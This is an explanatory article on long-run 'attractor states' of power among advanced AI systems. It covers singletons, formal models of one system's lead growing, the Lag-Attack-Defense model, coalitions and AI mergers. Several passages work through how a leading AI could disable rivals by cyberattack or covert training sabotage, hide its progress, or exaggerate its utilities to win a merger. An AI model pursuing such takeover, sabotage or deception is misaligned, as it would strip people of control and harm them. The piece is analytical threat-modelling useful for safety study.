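# Attractor states in the development of advanced AI systems and the risk of one system optimising a single utility function

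## What an attractor state in AI development is

An attractor state in AI development is a long-run arrangement of power among advanced AI systems and the people who build or control them. Events tend towards it from many starting points, and once reached, it sustains itself. Several companies and states are building such systems, so one system might come to dominate, a few rivals might hold each other in check, a great many might compete, or some might combine. Writers on AI have worried most persistently about a narrower possibility, in which a single system more capable than everything around it pursues one fixed objective that is not quite what people wanted.

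### Attractors and basins

The word "attractor" comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, which are systems that change over time according to a rule. A marble dropped onto an egg tray rolls about and comes to rest at the bottom of one of the hollows, and after a nudge it rolls back there. The bottom of the hollow is an attractor, and its basin of attraction is the set of all starting points from which a marble ends up there. Complexity Explorer's glossary entry *basin of attraction* compares this to a drainage basin, where all the surface water flows to the lowest point.

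An attractor is an equilibrium that survives small disturbances. A marble balanced exactly on the ridge between two hollows is also in equilibrium, since nothing pushes it either way, but it is not at an attractor, because a breath of air would make it roll off and it would not come back.

The higher the ridges around an attractor state, the larger the disturbance it can survive. A hard enough flick sends the marble into the next hollow, and a balance between two AI developers might likewise survive one of them gaining a lead of a few weeks but collapse under a lead of two years. If the ridges are so high that no likely event would carry the world across them, the result is lock-in, a state that is very unlikely to be reversed for a very long time. An attractor can also be a pattern of change. A pendulum clock returns to its regular swing after a knock, and a world of competing AI systems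 could similarly keep its overall pattern while individual systems rise and fall.

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) apply this picture to societies that adopt AI. They note that most coordination problems have several self-reinforcing solutions, some much better than others. A powerful AI system changes what each participant gains from each course of action, and the timing and scale of its release, among other details, may determine which of these solutions the society settles into.

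Nobody has written down the rule by which world politics changes, so "attractor" is a metaphor here, though a fairly careful one, and it may suggest more regularity than there is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios in which AI spreads against little opposition and society slides smoothly into breakdown. It predicts conflict within states and shifting coalitions between them, which would make the future depend heavily on particular events. That is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of the route, but a weaker objection to the idea of stable end points, because an accident can decide which one the world reaches. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, describes such a "frozen accident", in which one system gains a temporary lead by luck and makes it permanent before the others catch up.

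### The singleton and the decisive lead

Much of the vocabulary goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his short note *What is a Singleton?* (2005, published in a journal in 2006), he borrowed the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member, to describe a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

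The concept of a singleton is broader than world government. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine (one far beyond human ability) that no other entity could thwart, and a moral code that enforces itself because its followers favour one another. All of these could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that independent powers may be unable to solve. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the long growth of social organisation from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies, and to technologies such as surveillance, though he allowed that cryptography might make a singleton less likely. The historical trend is thin support, since it has so far produced large states and weak international institutions but no singleton.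 Bostrom also suggested that a singleton with good enough security technology might be perpetually stable, which would make it an attractor.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) put AI at the centre of the argument. It used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the lead that could produce a singleton, defined as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Takahashi's definition is stricter and requires the leader to have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents.

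An actor with such a lead need not use it to found a singleton. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how the first actor to gain the advantage could forcibly stop every other AI programme, by threat or military action, and so make its position permanent. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post that sketches possible futures, includes a story in which the leading state instead uses its AI to level the playing field and gives away its unilateral power.

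Two looser terms, "unipolar" and "multipolar", come from the study of international relations. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, call an outcome unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes the future, and multipolar if several do so by cooperating or fighting. Writers usually also call a future unipolar when one human group controls the dominant system, and reserve "multipolar" for cases in which no system can overpower all the others. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, however, counts nations rather than AI systems, so it classes as multipolar a world in which the nuclear powers jointly build one superintelligence that serves them all. That world would be unipolar if one counted AI systems. Counting systems is more useful when the concern is what an AI system itself will pursue, and counting nations is more useful when the concern is who gives it orders.

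### The vocabulary of goals

The terms for an AI system's objective come from decision theory and machine learning. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that chooses the action with the highest probability-weighted utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, U(o) is the utility of that outcome, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. Such an agent prefers an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0 to a guaranteed utility of 4, because the gamble's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 = 5.

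A proxy objective is a measurable target used in place of what people actually want. For example, a website may train its recommendation system to get clicks because it cannot measure whether readers were glad of what they found. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects for high scores on its objective. Choosing the best of a billion candidate programs applies far more pressure than choosing the better of two.

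### Candidate end points

The candidates for a lasting arrangement come down to five.

One dominant AI could make the top-level decisions itself. In Takahashi's version, a system gains a decisive strategic advantage through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each gain helps produce the next. Rivals can then hardly break its control of resources. Takahashi argues that to be safe from being outwitted, the system would need orders of magnitude more computing power than any other agent and would have to predict both environmental disturbances and its opponents' moves. Researchers use formal models of growth and attack to try to establish how large a head start would be enough.

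One human group could instead control a dominant AI. In one story in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a nuclear-armed state secretly builds superintelligence first and can then make arbitrary demands of every other country. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), such a group might stay in power through AI surveillance that identifies dissenters, AI supporters that are always loyal, and the ability to store and copy an entire regime. The loyalty of AI supporters is probably the most important of these, since regimes often fall when their soldiers and officials desert them. However, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* questions whether a state that won the race could remain internally stable.

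A few systems in balance would resemble the Cold War. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends aiming for a similar balance through deterrence between rival states, controls that keep AI chips and weaponisable systems from rogue actors, and measures to protect each state's economic and military strength. In Takahashi's multipolar scenario, treaties or other political forces stop every system before it gains a decisive advantage, but a later shift in power or an act of terrorism could still let one system gain it, which makes the balance a rather weak attractor.

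Takahashi calls a large competing population the ecosystem scenario. Unlike in a balance among a few, where someone could pull ahead but nobody does, the performance of AI systems levels off too early for anyone to pull ahead. People come to depend on a network of AI agents as they depend on the internet and the power grid, and nobody can shut down the whole network or predict what it will do. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, argues that a stable spread of power among many agents is more probable than a singleton because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware grows only as fast as physical constraints allow, and competitors stay close together.

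Several systems could also merge by replacing their separate goals with one agreed compromise. The result is again a single system, but its goal reflects each party's bargaining position at the time of the agreement. Bostrom's note describes a similar case without bargaining, in which all sufficiently advanced cultures would together form a singleton if they came to accept the same values.

The five leave out the possibility that AI never gets that far. Takahashi includes it as an "upper-bound" scenario, in which machines never learn to operate without human instructions. The five also leave open whether humanity fares well. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* lists existential catastrophe, the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, as a separate stable outcome, but allows that one or many AI systems could remain.

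### What counts as one system

AI systems are harder to count than states. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that tries to speed up its owner's internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from other companies, and one of these programs breaks into a defence contractor's network. The assistant and its copies could count as one agent, because they began as identical copies, or as eighteen, because each has its own task and memory. The outside models complicate the count further.

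*Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews the philosopher David Chalmers's list of candidate units: the model, the model running on particular hardware, the model running in one conversation regardless of hardware, and the conversation thread. The units based on a running model are hard to apply because of how companies deliver AI. A single conversation can move between machines, one chip can process many conversations in parallel, and a service can route one conversation through two different models. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) raises further questions, such as whether simultaneous runs of one model are different agents if they have separate memories and plans. It adds that ordinary users may feel able to recognise Anthropic's model Claude from its behaviour without having answered any of these questions.

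Much of this work aims to identify a mind or a party to hold responsible. A rougher test is enough for studying the distribution of power. Copies count as one system if they pursue the same goals and can act together on them. This is close to what Arbel and colleagues call thick identity, which picks out stable entities with distinct, coherent sets of goals. Ten thousand copies of a model that follow a common plan are therefore one system, while two copies that bargain for a buyer and a seller are two systems, at least while they follow their instructions. Market share is therefore a poor indicator of polarity. A world that ran entirely on one company's model could be multipolar, and a world with five leading models could be unipolar if those models shared a goal and a plan.

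Takahashi adds a physical limit on how far many copies can act as one. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which takes about 0.07 seconds to cover half the Earth's circumference. Theorems about distributed computing also imply that when the connection between two groups of copies fails, they must either wait to answer or risk contradicting each other. Takahashi grants that a system with time to spare can usually get round such failures, so the limit applies mainly to fast reactions. A worldwide population of copies could plan the next decade as a single agent but be only loosely coordinated when it has to respond within a tenth of a second.

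### Two claims that often travel together

The fear that a single AI will optimise a single utility function combines two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that power ends up with one system, and the second is that this system's goal is to maximise one fixed utility function.

The democratic world republic Bostrom describes is a singleton with no fixed utility function. He writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic", that it could contain an enormous variety of agents with disparate goals, and that its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what it does. Such a singleton might reverse its policies after every election without losing its supremacy.

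Trivedi and colleagues use an invented example to show how AI systems with fixed objectives can produce a collective failure without any one of them dominating. On a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027, three competing AI reservation systems, each built to maximise confirmed seats for its own users, learn to make phantom bookings. The restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms react to demand that does not exist. Hundreds of people cannot get a table while restaurants listed as fully booked are half empty, even though every system has met its objective.

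People treat the two claims as one partly because of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and continued operation. If it is right, a strong enough maximiser has a motive to become the only power. Another reason is that the combination would be worse than either part alone. Bostrom observes that when one state among many goes wrong, others can overtake it, its people can leave, and better-run neighbours can serve as a model for reform. A bad singleton has no neighbours, and if its objective is fixed, it also has no internal procedure for changing course. But evidence that one developer is pulling ahead does not support the separate claim that advanced AI systems will have fixed goals.

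The evidence on attractor states comes from formal models and philosophical arguments, controlled experiments on current AI systems, observations of past technology races and the AI industry, and surveys and written scenarios. No one has observed an end state, because no AI system has yet dominated the world or shared it with equals, and it would take a long time to confirm that such a state lasts. Every conclusion therefore rests on an inference from assumptions to their consequences, from weaker systems to stronger ones, from older technologies to AI, or from what informed people expect to what will happen.

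## Formal models of one system pulling ahead

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes the best-known route to a unipolar outcome. Several projects work towards the same level of AI, and one gets there first. If its system then improves fast enough, the head start grows into a decisive strategic advantage. The system can then stop its rivals and any newcomers, and instrumental convergence gives it a reason to do so, which results in a singleton.

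Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote a numerical example from Bostrom that shows how the argument depends on timing. In the example, a project with a six-month lead needs twelve months to take a system from human-level ability to superintelligence. The system reaches a "crossover" after nine months, when its own work begins to drive most of its further improvement, and the rest takes three months. The leader finishes in month 12, but the follower, which started in month 6, will not reach its crossover until month 15. With a lead of two weeks, the follower would be past its crossover and two weeks from finishing when the leader finished. For the follower to still be short of its crossover when the leader finishes, the lead has to be longer than the time from crossover to superintelligence, which is three months here.

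Even a system with a large lead in intelligence gains a lead in power only if it can take control of computers, factories or governments before anyone catches up. Millidge observes that among people, intelligence correlates only loosely with political and economic power. Technologically superior armies have also lost limited wars to opponents who cared more about the result, although a system that set out to disable its rivals' computers would not be fighting a limited war.

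Even an actor that could form a singleton might not do so. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use the bomb to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Its leaders had aims besides supremacy and could not be sure of winning with losses they would accept. An AI system that maximised one goal without limit might have fewer such reasons to hold back, so the argument that it would form a singleton if it could relies partly on the separate claim that advanced systems will have such goals.

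Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, object to the idea of a single mind that raises itself to godlike intelligence. They call it "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption" and look to the major transitions in evolution as a precedent. In one such transition, single cells evolved into multicellular organisms. This precedent leaves open who ends up with power, because a human body consists of trillions of cells and still acts as one organism. Intelligence could likewise be spread over many AI agents that together form one dominant system.

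### When a lead grows

A simple model of growth helps to establish when a lead widens. Let x be a system's capability, in any unit, and let it grow at the rate

dx/dt = k × x^p

where k sets the overall speed and p sets how strongly present capability feeds further growth. The leader starts at 1.2 and the follower at 1.0, and both have the same k and p.

A system's percentage growth rate is k × x^(p−1). If p is less than 1, this rate falls as x rises, so the leader grows by a smaller percentage than the follower and the ratio between them shrinks. If p equals 1, both grow by the same percentage. If p is greater than 1, the leader grows by a larger percentage and the ratio widens.

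For p = 0.5, the solution is x = (√x₀ + kt/2)², where x₀ is the starting level and t is time. At kt = 10, the leader is at about 37.2 and the follower at 36, a ratio of 1.03. For p = 1, the solution is x = x₀ × e^(kt), and the ratio stays at 1.2. For p = 2, the solution is x = 1/(1/x₀ − kt). The leader is at 3 and the follower at 2 when kt = 0.5, and they are at 30 and 5 when kt = 0.8. At kt = 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83, the leader's value becomes infinite while the follower is at 6.

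| p | Leader at kt = 0.8 | Follower at kt = 0.8 | Ratio at kt = 0.8 | What happens to the ratio later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.24 | 1.96 | 1.14 | shrinks towards 1 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.23 | 1.20 | stays at 1.2 |
| 2 | 30 | 5 | 6 | becomes infinite at kt ≈ 0.83 |

No real system could follow the last row for long. Capability depends on chips, electricity and experiments, which all take time to supply, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date because it leaves these limits out. At most, p = 2 could describe growth between two bottlenecks. Suppose a shortage of chips stops both systems at a level of 12. The leader gets there at kt = 0.75, when the follower is at 4. The follower gets there at about kt = 0.92, and the ratio returns to 1. For its threefold advantage to have a lasting effect, the leader would have to do something irreversible before the follower catches up.

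Both systems grow according to the same equation, so for any value of p, the follower reaches each level a fixed time after the leader. This delay is the time the follower takes to grow from 1.0 to 1.2, which is between 0.17 and 0.19 units of kt in all three cases. The value of p mainly affects how much the leader gains during the delay.

If one system has a permanently higher k, because it has more chips or better researchers, it pulls away even at p = 1. With k at 1.1 for the leader and 1.0 for the follower, the ratio between them doubles about every seven units of time.

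Copying helps the follower catch up. Followers learn from publications, from staff who change employer and sometimes from theft. Suppose copying adds c × (leader's level − follower's level) to the follower's growth per unit of time. At p = 1 and with equal k, any positive c brings the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's back towards 1. At p = 2, the ratio falls while k times the follower's level is less than c, and rises once it is more. With k = 1 and c = 3, for example, the ratio falls until the follower reaches a level of 3, and then the leader starts to pull away. Rivals can therefore stay close for a long time and still separate later. Millidge makes a similar point about the AI industry, where people who believe in an eventual singleton also expect a close race before it.

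### How fast capability must double

Millidge's condition for a decisive lead, published in January 2026, compares two lengths of time. Capability must double in much less time than the gap between the leader and its nearest competitor. If both systems grow exponentially, the leader's advantage is

ratio = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

If a system is three months ahead of a rival and capability doubles every four months, the system is 2^0.75, or about 1.7, times as capable as the rival. If capability doubles every month, it is 8 times as capable, and if capability doubles every week, it is 2^13, or about 8,000, times as capable. To be a hundred times as capable with the same lead, its capability would have to double roughly every two weeks.

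Early writers on recursive self-improvement expected doubling times of seconds to hours. Millidge explains that they assumed an AI system would think at about the clock speed of a processor, billions of steps per second. Today's language models produce at most a few thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, and training a successor takes roughly three to six months. A project with a three-month lead would barely complete one such cycle before its rival reached the level the project had started from.

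The diminishing returns that Millidge expects correspond to p below 1 in the growth model. The main evidence for them is the scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to the resources used in training. Each equal reduction in error takes about twice the resources of the one before. This evidence is suggestive, but error at predicting text is a poor measure of strategic ability. A small reduction in error could let an agent finish a long task in which it would otherwise lose its way.

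Some ways of improving a system are also faster than retraining it. Developers can improve the software that gives a model tools and memory as quickly as they can write code, and a future system might learn new skills while it works, as people do. Millidge grants both points and leans only "weakly" against expecting very rapid self-improvement. A system could still win after its growth levelled off if it was then far ahead of everyone else.

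The lead also has to last long enough for the system to use it. Millidge considers how a leading system might stop its competitors. Winning elections takes years. Buying up the world's computing power or hiring away every rival's staff would probably take more than a few months. A biological attack on rivals' employees might be feasible in weeks to months. A cyberattack is probably the quickest way. The leader could break into a competitor's computers and delete its model, or secretly introduce errors into its training. In a close race, only the last two methods could be fast enough, so the outcome depends heavily on how long attack and defence take.

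### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model from these quantities, using four parameters that are all lengths of time. Takeoff time is how long a new system needs before it acts on its own goals and can plan an attack or a defence. Lag time is the time between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's. Attack time and defence time are how long each action takes to plan and carry out. The simplest version has two systems that do not bargain. The leader always attacks as soon as it can, and the follower always defends as soon as it can. An attack permanently disables the follower unless the follower has finished its defence, in which case the attack always fails.

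Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader can attack after

takeoff time + attack time

and the follower can have its defence ready after

lag time + takeoff time + defence time

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out. One system therefore wins if

attack time < lag time + defence time

The condition favours the attacker. Because the follower starts later, it loses whenever defence takes at least as long as attack, however short the lag. If the lag is longer than the attack time, the leader wins before the follower has finished its takeoff.

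Nobody knows the true values, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat them as uncertain. In one of their examples, all three follow normal distributions. The lag has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 3, the attack time a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 3, and the defence time a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The lag and defence time then add up to 18 on average, 12 less than the attack time. The standard deviation of this gap is √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4, so the leader wins only if the gap differs from its average by at least about 2.75 standard deviations in the leader's favour, which has a probability of about 0.003. In their other example, the lag averages 60, the attack time 6 and the defence time 3, and the probability of a unipolar outcome is practically 1.

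The two examples differ mainly in how the lag compares with the attack time. This comparison also largely determines the result of an illustration that gives a probability of at least 0.92 for a unipolar outcome. The illustration assumes that the lag lasts months and an attack takes days, and 0.91 of the 0.92 comes from cases in which the lag is longer than the attack. These figures show how the model works and are not forecasts.

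A shortage of resources can reverse the result. If the attack time is 100, the defence time 50 and the lag 51, the follower needs 101 and the leader wins by one unit. If scarce computing power makes both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 while the follower needs only 75 + 51 = 126, so it survives. The shortage helps the follower here because it adds 50 to the attack time but only 25 to the defence time, while the lag stays the same.

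Takeoff time cancels out only if it is the same for both systems. If the leader needs 12 months and a follower that starts 3 months later needs 8, the follower finishes first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention one way this might happen: designing a system to respect human interests could slow it down. A careless project could then overtake a careful one that started first.

Their paper is still a draft. They wrote it during a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. The center's *Cameron Kirk-Giannini* page lists a journal for another paper from the fellowship but none for this one, and there is no sign of a published version.

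### Whether attack is faster than defence

Drawing on cybersecurity research, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attack to be faster. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. Suppose a piece of software has 100 flaws and each side can find only one, at random. There is a 1 per cent chance that they find the same one, so the attack almost always works. If the attacker finds ten at random and the defender has repaired 90 at random, the attacker still has about a two-in-three chance of holding at least one that works. If the defender has repaired 99, that chance drops to one in ten. Investment by both sides can therefore favour the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern that the political scientists Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described in 2019.

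Millidge, by contrast, thinks the current balance generally favours defence, especially once AI systems help the defenders, but suspects that a fully developed superintelligence would be very good at attack. The disagreement is partly about which stage of investment the contest will have reached. Human engineers can repair flaws before any takeoff begins, giving defenders a head start that could shorten the defence time considerably.

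The model's all-or-nothing outcomes are probably a bigger weakness. They imply that it makes no difference how capable the two systems are, so long as the times are the same. This is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein disagree with Bostrom, who thought that a takeoff that starts slowly and then speeds up would widen the gap between projects. They acknowledge that the disagreement disappears if outcomes are a matter of probability. Economists who study conflict use formulas for this purpose, and one that the draft suggests gives the leader a chance of winning of

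C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m)

where C₁ and C₂ are the computing power that the leader and the follower spend on the conflict, and m is how decisive an advantage is. If capability takes the place of computing power, this connects the model to the growth calculations. An advantage of 1.7 gives the leader a 63 per cent chance if m is 1 and 74 per cent if m is 2, which is a poor bet for a system that stands to lose a great deal. An advantage of 8,000 makes victory nearly certain.

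A second formula in the draft uses the difference between the two sides instead of the ratio. In the growth model with p = 0.5, the ratio shrinks towards 1, so the follower's chance of winning improves over time if only the ratio matters. But the difference grows from 0.2 at the start to about 1.2 at kt = 10 and 9.7 at kt = 100. If the outcome depends on the difference, the leader's chance of winning therefore rises towards certainty even though returns are diminishing. The argument that diminishing returns will lead to a balance of power depends on which formula suits a conflict between AI systems, and that is an open question.

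### Whether the leader would choose to attack

A leader that can win might still decide not to try. In the next version of the model Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat both systems as expected-utility maximisers. If q is the leader's estimate of its chance of success, it attacks when

q × U(victory) + (1 − q) × U(failure) > U(no attack)

This gives the lowest chance of success at which an attack is worthwhile:

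q > (U(no attack) − U(failure)) / (U(victory) − U(failure))

Suppose victory is worth 100 to the leader, leaving the follower alone is worth 10, and a failed attack is worth 0. The leader attacks if it sees more than a 10 per cent chance of success. If retaliation makes failure worth −200, it needs more than a 70 per cent chance. If failure is still worth 0 but victory is worth only 12, because the leader's goals are easy to satisfy and a rival hardly interferes with them, it needs more than an 83 per cent chance.

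Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect victory to be worth far more than peace, and peace somewhat more than failure. They conclude that the leader should nearly always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty, and that the follower should nearly always defend, because being caught without a defence is its worst outcome. The conclusion about the leader follows from the utilities they chose, which describe a system with ambitious goals that a rival would obstruct. The model shows how such a system would behave, but it gives no reason to think that developers will build one.

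Letting each system choose between attack and defence changes little. The follower could also attack, but it would succeed against a defending leader only if lag time + attack time < defence time, and the leader might strike first while the follower prepared. The leader would still prefer to attack, assuming that a failed attack leaves it no worse off than a successful defence. That assumption looks doubtful if a failed attack would unite everyone else against the attacker.

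Uncertainty about who is ahead makes a larger difference. Suppose two secret projects are six months apart, an attack takes nine months to prepare, a defence takes two, and neither system knows whether it is the leader. If month 0 is the end of the leader's takeoff, the leader can attack in month 9. The other system could have a defence ready in month 8, but an attack would not be ready until month 15, when the system might already have been out of action for six months. A system that thinks it has an even chance of being second therefore has a strong reason to defend, and if both defend, both survive. This protection depends on the uncertainty, however, and a system that could break into its rival's computers could probably also find out how far along the rival was.

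More rivals make a clean victory harder, because the leader must satisfy the condition against each of them and divide its resources between the attacks. If it has a 90 per cent chance against any one rival and the chances are independent, its chance of beating all of them is 59 per cent with five rivals and 35 per cent with ten. If all ten run the same software with the same flaw, the chances are not independent and the figure could stay close to 90 per cent, so they offer much less protection than ten different designs would.

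The multi-system version treats anything short of total victory as a failure. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that disabling a few key opponents might bring large rewards by itself, which suggests that a leader might remove its closest rival first and wait before taking on the next. A single-round model cannot represent this strategy or the other systems' response to it.

### Coalitions against the leader

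Millidge's main reason to expect several systems to survive is that they can combine against a leader. The leader may not need a sudden decisive advantage, because a larger system has more resources to invest and can outgrow the rest. Large human organisations eventually slow down as their departments and officials pursue their own interests, but copies of one AI system might largely avoid this problem. However, other systems can see the leader growing. In multiplayer strategy games, where early gains also compound, players form alliances against whoever is ahead, so a leader that could beat any one opponent cannot beat enough of them at the same time. These alliances often settle into two blocs of about equal strength.

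Millidge also sees the pattern in European history from about the seventeenth century, when alliances of rival powers became the main obstacle to any one empire's dominance. Internal disorder had done more to hold back earlier empires. Millidge acknowledges that the games are an imperfect guide, because their players communicate instantly and mostly play to win, while states have often communicated slowly and had other goals too.

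The growth model can be used to test how much protection a coalition gives against the leader, assuming five equal followers whose strengths add up. If growth is exponential, the leader is three months ahead and strength doubles every four months, the leader stays 1.7 times as strong as each follower, so any two followers could always outweigh it. If strength doubles every week, it would take more than 8,000 followers to outweigh the leader.

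With p = 2, a coalition of all five followers is stronger than the leader only until kt = 0.79, shortly before the leader's value becomes infinite at 0.83. If coordination problems waste two-fifths of the followers' strength, the leader overtakes the coalition earlier, at 0.75. If one unit of kt is a year, the leader goes from being 1.5 times as strong as each follower to being stronger than all five combined in about three and a half months. Governments have sometimes formed alliances faster than that, but only against threats they could see. If the leader hid its progress for the first two of those months, the followers would have about six weeks to respond.

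Combining AI systems may also add less strength than combining armies, because five systems with the same unrepaired flaw are as vulnerable as one. Members of a coalition could shorten everyone's defence time by sharing repairs, but only if they trust each other enough to reveal their weaknesses. Each member also gains if the others bear the burden of confronting the leader, and the leader can offer some of them a separate deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that such deals would hold, because a leader that received concessions would still benefit from attacking afterwards. If they are right, potential members have a reason to refuse the leader's offers and side with the coalition.

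Millidge adds that a balance on Earth could fail much later, when systems expand into space. Whoever settles a region of space first can probably defend it easily. A system that could keep its rivals from launching spacecraft for long enough, perhaps by controlling most of the available energy, would end up with nearly all the resources beyond Earth, even if it never defeated any of them on Earth.

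### The claim that one system is inevitable

*Godlike Causal Eventuality*, a blog post by ninjahawk, makes the strongest claim for a unipolar attractor. It discusses the theory in Langley's unreviewed preprint of May 2026 on a "singleton attractor". According to the post, one dominant agent is the "inevitable long-run attractor" wherever agents can recursively improve themselves, and the first agent to cross a critical level of capability wins. The preprint makes a weaker claim. The project includes ten simulation scripts, and ninjahawk reports that the conditions for avoiding the outcome are much stricter than earlier work suggests.

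The claim is false when stated that generally. In the growth model with p = 0.5, both systems use their capability to improve themselves, and the ratio between them shrinks towards 1. With p = 1 and equal speeds, the ratio stays constant. A single winner requires a further assumption, such as growth that becomes more than proportional above the critical level, a permanent advantage in speed, or a successful attack. Copying must also be too slow to close the gap, and coalitions must be too weak or too late.

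The results depend mostly on the assumption about growth above the critical level, because a threshold matters only if growth changes above it. Simulations can show what a growth rule implies, but not whether AI research follows it. Testing that would require measuring how much faster research goes when the systems doing it become twice as capable, with people, chips and everything else held constant. If research went 1.4 times as fast, p would be about 0.5 and the leader's relative advantage would shrink. If it went four times as fast, p would be 2, and even a small lead could become decisive before the next bottleneck.

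## Theory of several advanced systems existing together

Several advanced AI systems may not coexist for long, even if none gets far enough ahead to defeat the others. They could decide to combine, and if they keep competing, the competition could change the goals they pursue and how much influence people have.

### Trading or merging

Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. Trade involves bargaining and enforcing contracts, and the companies miss some good deals because each hides information from the other. A merger removes these costs but adds agency costs, because managers and staff pursue their own interests instead of the owners'. In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list about the far future, Dai (2008) pointed out that AI systems face the same choice but could avoid most of the agency costs. Two systems could build a third that maximises a weighted average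 of their utility functions, then hand over everything they know and own. They would have to check the new system's goal only once, while building it. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing system is running. Any society of AI systems might therefore merge voluntarily into a singleton.

Systems could also replace their own goals with a common one, and a trusted third party could confirm that they had all done so. Dai noticed that this version might stop once only two groups remained, because there would be no third party to check them.

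Dai's 2019 post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* responds to the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued that people could live safely among far more capable machines if the machines kept peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. Machines that can merge do not need those laws, so people could lose that protection. The post also discusses corrigible systems, which let people shut them down or change them. A corrigible system probably could not merge with one that was not corrigible, and it might lose out to systems that were free to merge.

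A second post, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, describes how the same outcome could arise without explicit utility functions. Copies of one AI system, all loyal to the same person, could run a company of almost any size without the conflicts of interest that slow down large human organisations. A state could put its whole economy under one such system and outcompete states that did not. However, copies with identical goals can still lack local knowledge or repeat one another's mistakes, so the largest organisation would not necessarily be the most efficient.

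### A merger between two maximisers

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi explains why the successor would maximise a weighted average. Take two parties that each maximise expected utility and agree on how probable every outcome is. A joint plan is Pareto optimal if no other plan would make one party better off without making the other worse off. According to the theorem, every Pareto optimal plan maximises

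w × U + (1 − w) × V

for some weight w between 0 and 1, where U and V are the two parties' utility functions. Bargaining over the plan then comes down largely to bargaining over w.

Suppose the two systems agree on a successor that maximises 0.6U + 0.4V, and it has three plans to choose from.

| Plan | U | V | 0.6U + 0.4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve only the first system's goal | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Divide the resources | 7 | 8 | 7.4 |
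| Serve only the second system's goal | 0 | 10 | 4.0 |

The successor divides the resources. If the systems fought a war instead, each would have an even chance of getting its favourite plan, but the war would destroy a fifth of the value, reducing it from 10 to 8. Each system's expected value from fighting would be 0.5 × 8 = 4, so both gain from the merger.

The weights do not divide the benefits in proportion. Any weight on U between about 0.22 and 0.73 leads to the same compromise. At a weight of 0.75, the first plan scores 7.5 and the compromise only 7.25, so the second system gets nothing and would have done better to fight. The weights are also meaningless until the systems agree on units. If the second system could convince the first that its utilities were six times their real size, its favourite plan would score 24 against 23.4 for the compromise, and it would get everything.

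Even without a race or conquest, a merger of this kind would leave one system maximising one fixed utility function. People would have a share in the compromise only if one of the founding systems cared about them or they had something to bargain with.

Less than two months after proposing mergers, Dai described two cases in which they go wrong, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). In one, a system gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and another gets 1 if at least 60 per cent becomes staples. At most one can succeed, and both could fail, for instance by fighting a ruinous war. A successor that gives the two goals equal weight will pursue whichever is slightly more likely to succeed, so the other system refuses to merge. Both might accept a successor that chose between the goals by tossing a coin, but an expected-utility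 maximiser never values a toss between two outcomes more highly than the better of the two. This obstacle is probably smaller than it looks, because the systems could toss the coin first and then build a successor that pursues the winner's goal, as long as neither could back out after seeing the result.

Dai's other case is harder to work around because it depends on beliefs. Two systems find a safe whose contents are worth 3 to each of them. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which is worth 2 if spent elsewhere. Each system is 90 per cent sure of a different combination, so on its own it would expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its guess and would go ahead. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45 per cent chance, expect only 1.35 and leave the safe alone. Each system would refuse to merge because it would lose what it considers a good opportunity.

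### When the parties disagree about the facts

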